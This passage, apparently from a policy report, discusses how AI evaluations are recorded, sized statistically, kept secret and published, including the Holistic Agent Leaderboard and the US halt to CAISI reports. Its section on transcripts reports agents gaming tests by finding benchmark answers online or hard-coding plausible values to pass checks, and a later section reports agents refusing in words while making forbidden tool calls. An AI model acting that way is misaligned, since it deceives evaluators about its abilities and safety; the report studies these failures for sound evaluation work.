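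A change can be large enough to spoil a comparison. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT models for 18 months on the same task, predicting a physical property of materials. The error shifted sharply within one day in November 2024, when OpenAI changed an endpoint. Providers also withdraw models. During *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, a provider classed one of the judge models as legacy and its endpoint began rejecting requests, so the researchers could not collect that model's marks for the English essays.

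The researchers in that study had every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, partway through and at the end, so that they could detect a change in behaviour. Evaluators can also record the exact identifier and access date of each hosted model, as *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) did. These measures help to detect a change, but they can't restore the old model. Only the company that holds the weights can do that, so a regulator who wants to repeat a test a year later would need the developer to keep the tested version, and the software that served it, in working order.

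### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The largest public attempt to hold these settings constant for agents is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), led by researchers at Princeton University. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks of web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000 in total. Earlier results were a poor basis for comparison because only two of the nine benchmarks had results for at least four of the models with the same scaffold. In the 2026 conference version, Kapoor and colleagues explain that they chose from 30 benchmarks and had also wanted to cover cybersecurity, but left it out because such a test was hard to fit into their harness. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about dangerous abilities, though the faults it uncovered could occur in any agent test.

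Their harness standardised how agents connect to benchmarks. A scaffold only has to provide one function that receives a task and returns an answer. The benchmark supplies the tasks, files, time limits and scoring. Like Inspect, the harness runs each task in its own environment and records every call to a model. It also calculates what each run cost. It keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's because the two often need different versions of the same package. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Setting up a new benchmark had previously taken up to a week of one person's work.

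Some things remained outside the group's control. Under the harness's default, "high" reasoning effort allowed Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens (pieces of text), while OpenAI did not disclose what its settings meant. When a provider refused a request because the harness had sent too many, some scaffolds failed without reporting an error, and the scorer counted the failure as a wrong answer. The group also lacked the money to run most set-ups more than once.

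Single runs limit what one can conclude from the study's best-known result. The group compared lower and higher reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The abstract describes this as "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. A count of 21 out of 36 is also close to what chance would produce if the extra effort made no difference. Even so, the result means that evaluators can't assume the highest setting will bring out a model's best performance, and have to try several.

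#### What the logs revealed

The group then searched 2,184 transcripts from four benchmarks with Docent, which uses a language model to look for behaviours described to it. People checked samples of what Docent had flagged and agreed with it in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the behaviour. They did not measure how much it had missed, so the true number of problems may be higher.

The most serious discovery was that the official code for τ-bench leaked test data. It includes a scaffold that shows the model a few worked examples before it starts, and the file of examples for the airline tasks contained tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard them all. The problem had not been visible in the scores.

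Agents also took shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of long web searches, an agent found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible values into their programs to pass the automatic tests.

Other faults lowered scores. Agents met an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing software package, in 40% of failed tasks and 11% of successful ones on CORE-Bench, 44% and 28% on SciCode, and 56% and 2% on AssistantBench. This does not prove that the obstacles caused the failures, because an agent might have failed later anyway, and the group could not afford to rerun each task with its obstacle removed. Contradictory instructions also lowered scores. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should leave the answer blank if they can't find the information,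 but the scaffold had its own way of signalling failure. Some models therefore explained why they had no answer, and the scorer marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

On CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code behind published research, Claude Opus 4.5 later scored 42% with the group's own scaffold. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a version that used Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard*. Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's website, gives that version's automatic score as 77.8%, and 95.5% after people corrected grading errors by hand. The group declared the benchmark solved. If CORE-Bench had been a test for a dangerous ability, the first result would have missed more than half of what the model could do. Switching every model to Claude Code would not have been safe either, since Batzner and colleagues note that it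 lowered the score of the earlier Opus 4.1.

The leaderboard has now grown to 26,597 runs, but the group has stopped adding new models while it studies how reliably agents perform.

### When different tests of an ability disagree

Fixing every setting doesn't guarantee that two different tests will agree, and disagreement is often informative. The Princeton leaderboard has three benchmarks in which agents find information or carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI's o3 leads on AssistantBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on GAIA and GPT-5 on Online Mind2Web. Each leader uses a different scaffold, and not every model has run on every benchmark, so a reader can't tell whether the results reflect different strengths in the models or differences in the scaffolds. Comparing results across benchmarks is useful only if evaluators keep the rest of the set-up as similar as they can.

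Tests of what a model says and tests of what it does sometimes measure different things. Masters and colleagues reanalysed the published data of GAP, a benchmark that makes harmful requests to agents with tools. Of 4,855 responses whose text was safe, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call, and in nearly all of those the agent had refused the request in words. An evaluator who scored only the text would rate these agents as safe. Anyone who reports that "the model refuses harmful requests" therefore has to state whether they scored words, actions or both.

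### Rollout Cards

Masters and colleagues could make this discovery without running a model because GAP's creators had published records of both the text and the tool calls. Most evaluators publish only a score or the final answers. Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a "rollout card" with each result (a rollout is a run). Its main part is a full record of each run: the task, the state of the environment, every message and tool call, the files produced, the timing, and whether the run finished, failed or was cancelled.

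The card also gives the rules used to calculate each published score from these records, and the version of the scoring code. Each score has a "drops manifest", a list of what the calculation left out, such as timing or crashed runs. The manifest also lists anything the evaluator withheld from publication and why, so a card can accompany a test whose details must stay secret.

The researchers examined the code of 50 popular projects for testing and training models to see how each handles failures. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped failures without a visible count, some counted them as wrong answers, and a few recorded them elsewhere. The researchers also found 37 cases in which two projects would compute a different success rate, cost or time from the same evidence. These cases came from a search for discrepancies, so they show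 that the problem exists but not how often it affects published scores. The finding about failures is stronger because it held for all 50 projects.

Evaluators can also use full records to answer questions that arise later. Using another published set of records, Masters and colleagues calculated that the typical failed run of a team of agents used about seven times as much text as the typical successful one, which the original report had not covered. A regulator could likewise check old logs to see whether earlier models had shown a newly discovered kind of misbehaviour.

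The researchers have released software that produces the cards, along with 21 examples. They acknowledge that a card cannot stop an evaluator from choosing flattering measures or publishing only some results. A card's value to a regulator therefore depends on someone making sure the evaluator hands over all the runs.

### Every Eval Ever

Batzner and colleagues address a different difficulty, which is that evaluators store results in incompatible formats. Their *Every Eval Ever* is a shared format and a public database. Each entry has up to five parts:

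- the source of the result, including whether the model's developer or an outside party ran the test
- the model, and the service or software through which the evaluator reached it
- settings such as temperature and the number of samples
- the scores, with the meaning and range of each measure and any estimate of uncertainty
- optionally, the individual questions, answers and tool calls

Converters automatically translate logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

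The collection is good evidence of how much evaluators leave out. Averaged across the 31 formats the results came in, 23% of entries included the temperature, 23% the limit on answer length, and 27% the service that ran the model. If every entry counts equally, the service is missing from 98%. Even a team with the same model could repeat almost none of these results with confidence.

The name of a metric can also mislead. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text if the calculation averages over tokens and 8.79 if it averages over words. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, and papers often omit which calculation produced the number.

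The format accepts incomplete entries because the database would otherwise have to reject most existing results. It also accepts conflicting entries, such as the two scores for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, and a reader can see that these came from different harnesses. These rules make sense for a public database, but a regulator would need to make many of the optional fields compulsory. The format is also weaker for tests that involve images, human preferences or several agents working together.

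### A minimum record for a regulator

A regulator needs the complete run records of a rollout card, in a common format like that of *Every Eval Ever*. El Filali and Bedar argue that the tests, thresholds and grading rules are part of the evidence that a developer has complied with its obligations, so the record has to include them. The table shows a record that would be enough to recheck a result, with invented details for the login test.

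| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Tester | An outside evaluator paid by the developer, testing from 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Purpose | Measures ability to repair login flaws; results above 80% trigger a review |
| Model | Exact version, digital fingerprint of its weights, numerical precision, host, safeguards switched off |
| Tasks | Version 1.2, 100 programs, with a fingerprint of each file |
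| Prompt and scaffold | Full text of every prompt; Inspect's `react` agent, with the version of the code |
| Settings and budget | Temperature, reasoning effort, limits of 30 messages and 20 minutes, one submission |
| Sandbox and tools | Fingerprint of the sandbox image, versions of all tools, no internet access |
| Scoring | Version of the hidden tests; for a judge model, also its version, instructions and every verdict |
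| Runs | 500 started: 480 finished, 12 reached a limit and counted as failures, 8 crashed and did not count |
| Result | 312 successes in 492 counted runs, or 63.4%; 62.4% if the crashes count as failures |
| Evidence | All transcripts and final files, and a list of anything removed, with reasons |

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. Evaluators can edit ordinary logs, but if they send the regulator hashes of the logs as soon as a test ends, the regulator can detect later changes. Hashes can't reveal runs that the evaluator never reported, so the regulator would also need notice of each test before it starts, or a direct copy of the logs as the harness writes them.

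With this record, a regulator could recompute the 63.4% in an afternoon and see that the eight crashes barely affect it. Repeating the test would also require the tasks, which the regulator might have to keep confidential, and access to the same model. If the model is hosted, the evaluator should ask it a small set of fixed questions before and after the test and record the answers. If the regulator asks the same questions a year later and the answers have clearly changed, a different score on the login test may be due to a change in the service rather than a mistake by the evaluator.

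## How many tasks and repeat runs a reliable score needs

A regulator who recomputes the login test's 63.4% can confirm that the evaluator counted correctly, but the model's true success rate may still be several points higher or lower. The size of that error depends mainly on the number and variety of tasks, and also on how many times the model attempted each one.

### The error in a single score

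In the simplest case, the model attempts each task once, and the tasks are an independent random sample of all the tasks the evaluator could have set. If the model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that passes 60% of 100 tasks, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. In about 95% of such tests, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the evaluator should report 60%, plus or minus about 10 points. Because n is under a square root, halving this margin takes four times as many tasks. At the same pass rate, a margin of 5 points takes about 370 tasks, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,200.

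Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score, which was rare at the time. But the usual error bars are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% range contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every task or none, the error bar has zero width because p(1 − p) is zero, as though the result were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian range or the Wilson interval, an older formula included in standard statistical software. For a model that passes 20 tasks out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Accurate error bars for small tests matter when measuring dangerous abilities, because specialists have to write the tasks and a test may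 contain only a few dozen.

### Tasks that resemble one another

The formula also understates the error when tasks come in groups. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 tasks by planting ten flaws in each of ten programs. A model that can analyze one of the programs well will probably find most of the flaws in that program, so the test provides much less evidence than 100 unrelated tasks would.

Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the squared standard error by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the whole group always passes or fails together. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each school mathematics problem into many variants. At that correlation,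 100 problems made from ten templates give only about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws, scores on such sets had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. Error bars that ignored the grouping contained the right score only about half the time.

Real software tasks are less alike. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 Python projects, and Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects are about as informative as 26 chosen at random from the whole set. Evaluators can estimate the correction for related tasks from the test's own results. Miller did this for a reading test with several questions about each passage, and the correction tripled the standard error. This method is unreliable when a test has only a few groups of related tasks, and Qiu shows that results from earlier models are then a better guide.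 For a typical system on SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

### Comparing two models

Comparing two scores takes more tasks than measuring one, because both contain error. By convention, researchers want no more than a 5% chance of announcing a difference between two equally good models (5% significance), and at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they care about (80% power). If each model takes its own set of tasks, the number each one needs is about

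(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²

where d is the difference to detect and the two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% standards. For a 5-point difference between models near 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.48/0.0025, or about 1,500 tasks per model. SWE-bench Verified has a third of that number, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. With one run per task and separate samples of 89, the smallest difference that meets these standards is about 21 points.

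Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same tasks and comparing their results task by task. The models will usually pass many of the same tasks and fail many of the same tasks, and only the tasks on which they differ help to separate them. Miller calls this gain in precision "free". If the correlation between the two models' results is 0.5, pairing halves the number of tasks needed.

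| Difference to detect, near 60% | Tasks per model, tested separately | Shared tasks, if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 190 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 750 |
| 2 points | 9,400 | 4,700 |

Pairing requires the result of every task for both models, so two published averages are not enough.

### What repeat runs add

Repeating a task reduces the random variation in its result but adds no new tasks to the test. Miller considers a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, from tasks the model never passes to tasks it always passes. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the squared standard error by a third, and four reduce it by half. More runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining error comes from the choice of tasks.

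The login test had 492 counted runs on 100 programs. If every run were independent, the error on the 63.4% score would be about 4 points either way. If the model always repaired some programs and never repaired the others, the extra runs would add nothing, and the error would be about 9 points. The true error lies between these figures, and the evaluator can estimate it from how consistent the results were for each program. The AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a statistical framework for layered data, such as runs grouped by task and tasks grouped by subject. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, likewise separates the sources of variation and estimates the difficulty of each question.

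Repeats are more useful for a narrower question, such as whether one agent beats another on exactly these tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. In two runs at that setting, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first and "Let me check" in the second. In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

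Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical variation between runs, detecting a 5-point improvement on these 500 tasks takes two complete runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Each repeat costs as much as the first run. These counts leave out the error from the choice of tasks, which is why they look small beside the 1,500 tasks above. An agent that reliably scores higher on these 500 tasks could still score lower on a different 500.

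### At least one success, or success every time

An average over runs can hide a difference that matters for safety. A model that passes the same half of the tasks every time and a model that passes every task half the time both score 50%, but someone who can keep trying can complete many more tasks with the second. Two measures distinguish the two models. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. Pass^k, read as "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed.

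Evaluators usually estimate both from a larger number of runs. If a task has c successes in n runs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

Suppose the model repairs one login program in 6 of 10 runs, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Four contain only failures, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Twenty contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%.

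Pass@k suits misuse, because a criminal can try again after a failure and may need to succeed only once. It is most realistic when the criminal can tell which attempt worked, as an intruder can when breaking into a network. Someone with ten different answers about growing a microbe may be unable to tell which is right, so pass@k can overstate the danger of written advice. The choice of k also matters, because pass@5 is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can make a thousand attempts.

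Pass^k suits tests of dependability, such as whether an agent follows a company's rules with every customer, and tests of safeguards, which have to hold every time. If a refusal counts as success, pass^k is the chance that the model refuses all k attempts at a harmful request. One minus that figure is the attacker's pass@k, the chance that at least one of the k attempts works.

These measures can't be calculated reliably from the average score alone, because tasks can differ in difficulty. Raising the average score p to the power k gives the rate of success on all k runs only if every task is equally hard. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and tested GPT-4o, now an old model, which completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single run and about 25% on all eight of eight runs. The formula gives 0.61^8, or about 2%. Yao and colleagues also ran each task at least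 40 times with another model and found a wide range of difficulty. Suppose an agent always passes 25 tasks out of 100 and passes each of the others 48% of the time. Its average is 61%, but its pass^8 is about 25%, because it passes the 25 easy tasks on every run.

Unequal difficulty also makes retries less useful than the average score would imply. In the runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with one scaffold. If all tasks were equally hard, it would succeed at least once in five runs (pass@5) on 99% of them and in all five (pass^5) on 10%. The measured figures were 76.2% and 49.1%. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate pass@k and pass^k from a published average, and has to estimate them from repeated runs of each task.

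### When a failure never appears

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, and a test may finish without finding one. If a failure happens with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. By this result, known as the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n.

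A safeguard that holds in 300 attempts could still fail up to 1% of the time. To lower that limit to one in 10,000, the evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, and even that rate would mean 100 failures in a million conversations. The trials must also resemble real use and be independent, so running each of ten prompts 30 times does not count as 300 independent trials.

The same rule limits what an evaluator can conclude when a model fails at a dangerous task. If it fails 30 times out of 30, its chance of success could still be nearly 10% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who tried 30 times would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

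### Tests with fewer tasks

Running many tasks repeatedly is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same information from fewer tasks and runs. Many of these methods use item response theory, which comes from the design of school examinations. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half, and the result gives the most information about the model's ability. A task that the model has a 95% chance of passing gives about a fifth as much.

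Researchers can use the results of many earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is, then pick a small set that predicts a new model's score on the rest. *tinyBenchmarks* cut the MMLU exam from about 14,000 questions to 100 this way, with an error of about 2%, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). A random sample of 100 questions would have a much larger error. The extra precision comes from the earlier models' results, so it depends on the same questions being easy or hard for the new model.

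Flash-HELM saves computing by ranking weak models less precisely than strong ones. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, designed it for Stanford's HELM benchmark, reasoning that nobody needs to know whether a weak model is 30th or 33rd. It first estimates a model's rank from a sample of 20 examples. If the rank is clearly too low to justify more precision, the test stops. Otherwise it continues with 50, 200 and 1,000 examples, and finally the full set. On seven models not used to design the method, the ranks were close to those from the full benchmark, with up to 200 times less computing. Perlitz and colleagues also found that removing whole subjects made the ranking much less reliable than removing examples within each subject.

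*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes testing agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. On seven benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, a roughly two- to threefold reduction. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the saving for agent tests at 2 to 3.5 times, compared with 100 to 200 times for static tests, which consist of fixed questions with short answers.

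Part of the reason is that agent benchmarks have far fewer tasks to cut. A hundredfold cut would leave about 650 of HELM's roughly 65,000 examples, but less than one of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Each remaining task also needs a complete run, which takes many model calls and depends partly on chance. Earlier results are a weaker guide, because a new scaffold can change which tasks are hard. The filter also needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it fails if too few tasks are of middling difficulty. On the scientific benchmark SciCode, only 4 of 65 tasks qualified.

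### Ranks and thresholds

Most of this work aims to rank models correctly. Ndzomga measured how well reduced tests preserved the ranking, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best selection methods scored between 0.90 and 0.96, even with unfamiliar scaffolds or newer agents. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less dependable, accounting for between 54% and 90% of the variation depending on how Ndzomga split the agents. A reduced test can therefore rank two agents correctly while giving inaccurate estimates of their scores.

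That is enough for a leaderboard, but a regulator usually wants to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must have stronger safeguards. Knowing that a new model is the strongest so far doesn't answer this, because it may be just below the threshold or far above it. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability. The filter discards tasks that almost no earlier agent could do, and a new dangerous ability may first appear as success on those tasks. A large jump in ability, which is what evaluators of frontier models are looking for, can also make the chosen tasks too easy. Reduced tests are still useful for checking the many versions of a model that a developer produces during training, and the developer can keep the full test for the version it plans to release.

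The full test needs enough tasks to support the decision that depends on it. In the login test, a score above 80% triggers a review. If a model's true rate is 75%, showing that it is below 80% takes about 530 independent tasks at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. With 100 tasks, a score of 75% has a Wilson interval of about 66% to 82%, which includes the threshold. A regulator therefore has to decide in advance whether the score or the top of its interval must be below 80%. If only the score counts, a developer could pass a small test by luck. Requiring the top of the interval to be below 80% makes a small test harder to pass, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger one.

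## What can be published and what must be kept secret

If the evaluator in the login example publishes all 100 broken programs, anyone can check them for mistakes. But a developer can also train its next model on them, which would make a score above 80% weaker evidence that the model can repair login flaws in general. The evaluator can publish some parts of the test and keep others secret, because the parts carry different risks.

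| Part of the test | What publishing it allows | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Others can find faults and reuse the code | Little, though an agent could exploit a known fault |
| Tasks | Experts can check that they are fair, and anyone can try them on other models | Training on the tasks, tuning to them, spreading dangerous detail |
| Answers and scoring rules | Others can find wrong answers and loopholes | The same, usually to a greater degree |
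| Scaffold | Others can repeat the result or improve on it | A ready-made tool for attackers |
| Logs | Others can recompute the score and look for cheating | Exposing the tasks, the answers and any attack that worked |
| Scores | Buyers, researchers and legislators can compare models | Helping attackers choose a model |
| Decision rule | Anyone can see whether a result should have led to action | Developers aiming just below the threshold |

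Harness code is the safest part to publish. The Princeton group could trace the leak in τ-bench to a file of worked examples because the benchmark's code was public. It is harder to decide whether to publish a scaffold for hacking. Changing the scaffold nearly doubled one model's score on CORE-Bench, and a scaffold that helped as much with break-ins would also be useful to criminals.

Logs and answers can be more dangerous than the tasks themselves. The log of a successful hacking run contains a working attack. In biology, a question about why an experiment failed may be harmless, but its grading guide lists the steps a correct answer must include.

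Keeping the decision rule secret protects much less than keeping the tasks secret. A developer that knows a score above 80% triggers a review might stop improving its scaffold at 79%. But if the rule is secret, nobody outside the regulator can tell whether it was applied to every company alike. Publishing the rule and keeping the tasks private is a reasonable compromise, since developers would find it hard to aim for 79% on tasks they have never seen.

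### How a published test wears out

Contamination happens when a test's tasks or answers enter a model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Scale AI, 2024) measured the effect using about 1,200 new problems written to match GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Agents with internet access can also find published answers during the test, as some did on AssistantBench.

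A developer can tune to a test without copying any of it, for example by training on similar tasks or by trying many versions of a model and reporting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Secret tasks do not prevent this if the developer learns the score each time. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions to a private test of 100 tasks, and each has a true success rate of 60%. If their results are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 69% on average. An evaluator can reduce this by limiting the number of submissions, or by testing only the version the developer intends to release.

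Publishing a recipe for a weapon is irreversible, whereas evaluators can replace a contaminated test. The WMDP benchmark, a set of more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, therefore excluded sensitive material when it was released in 2024. Anyone can use the remaining questions, but they test knowledge related to the most dangerous information rather than the information itself.

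### Keeping part of a test private

The cheapest protection is a marker string, also called a canary. The evaluator puts the same long random code in every file of a test so that developers can remove any page containing it from their training data. If a model can later complete the code, it has probably trained on at least some of those pages. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, carried such a code, but OpenAI found that parts of the benchmark had entered GPT-4's training data and excluded BIG-bench from its reported results. Marker strings depend on developers' care and honesty, and they fail when someone copies or translates a task without the code.

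An evaluator can publish some tasks and keep comparable ones secret as a held-out set. A model that does much better on the public tasks has probably trained on them or on something similar. This method works only if the developer cannot see the secret tasks. In January 2025 the research group Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI, which had funded its FrontierMath benchmark, had access to many of the problems and solutions, but not to a held-out set. Until shortly before then, outsiders had assumed that developers could not see any of the test.

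Using a held-out set can also expose it. When an evaluator tests a hosted model, the developer's servers receive every task, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to store them. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to use private test sets without risking contamination. Each set's owner restricts access differently, which made it hard to obtain results for the Inspect Evals collection. The researchers propose a central, trusted procedure for keeping such sets and running models on them.

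NIST has long used public methods with private tasks. In its tests of face-recognition software, developers hand over their programs and NIST runs them on its own machines, so the images never leave its control. It has still published results that were awkward for the industry. In 2019 it reported that many of the 189 programs it tested wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white ones. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a similar scheme for AI models that interpret images. Participation is voluntary, NIST keeps the data in a closed environment, and the results will be public. The first three tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public safety. Frontier developers are much less willing than makers of face-recognition software to hand over their products, so a regulator might have to require them to do so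 or run the tests inside the company.

Evaluators can also replace the tasks regularly. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. It found that DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after the models' release, which suggests the models had seen some of the earlier ones. Contests supply new problems at almost no cost, but specialists have to write new tasks about pathogens. The evaluator also has to make sure that new tasks are as hard as the old ones, or a change in difficulty will look like a change in the model.

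Some evaluators share a secret test with a few organisations they trust. SecureBio, a non-profit, restricts access to its difficult questions on practical virology. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reported results on them, which has allowed some comparison between companies without putting the questions online. Those companies could still tune their models to the questions, and independent virologists without access cannot check them for errors.

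A second institute can also review a test or help run it. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on public and private benchmarks. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. K3 also completed an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the best two models. The institutes warned that the network had no active defenders and had been built with a route for the attacker.

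Because they published the counts, a reader can calculate that K3's true success rate on that network could be from about 2% to 40%. The report is much weaker evidence that a second institute catches the first one's mistakes. The two worked together and published one set of results, so an error in their shared set-up could have misled both. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The British testers may have found weaknesses that the Americans missed, or the Americans may have reported theirs privately.

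### The US halt to public reports

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, called for a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The result determines which models count as "covered frontier models", and the government asks developers for early access to those models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order did not define the term. IAPS, a policy institute, counted the method for deciding which models are covered among the main questions the order left open.

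A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISSI, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings within the government. In November, the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

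The centre still published some work during the halt. The joint report on K3 appeared on 23 July, and the centre's website also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. On 24 November the centre invited comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to uplift trials. These exceptions concern Chinese models and general methods, so the halt seems to have applied mainly to findings about American models.

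Reports on Chinese models may have become narrower too. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why the centre no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. Under the administration's own AI plan, the centre was supposed to publish such findings "as appropriate". In November 2025, CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, but the K3 report covers only hacking. Some of that difference may be technical, since the institutes said that the way K3 was hosted limited which hacking tests they could run.

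#### The case for secrecy

According to Gizmodo, the instruction followed growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The argument for keeping the test tasks themselves secret is convincing. A realistic hacking test may use flaws that software companies have not yet fixed, or methods that the National Security Agency (NSA) has learned from watching foreign attackers. Publishing either would help other attackers and show foreign governments what the agency knows. Secret tasks are also harder to train on.

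Keeping scores secret is harder to justify once a model is public, because attackers can test it themselves, including with open benchmarks such as ExploitBench. Developers also publish their own hacking results. The K3 report said that the model could sometimes take over a weakly defended network, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for letting anyone download it. If that was safe to publish, a similar score for an American model that is already on sale and has more safeguards should usually be safe too. It is better to withhold a score for an unreleased model, or a description of a safeguard that still fails, until the developer has dealt with the problem.

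Classification can create new risks. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target. A classified test of a hosted model also requires one side to give up control, because either the NSA sends secret tasks to the company's servers or the company brings its most valuable model into a government facility.

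#### The critics' case

*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains an appeal from a Republican who accepts much of the security argument. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology, so he asked for publication only "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Secrecy therefore harms security too, because defenders lose information they could have used.

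According to ABC News, critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. The story gives no example of this, but because the reports are unpublished, outsiders could not easily detect it if it happened.

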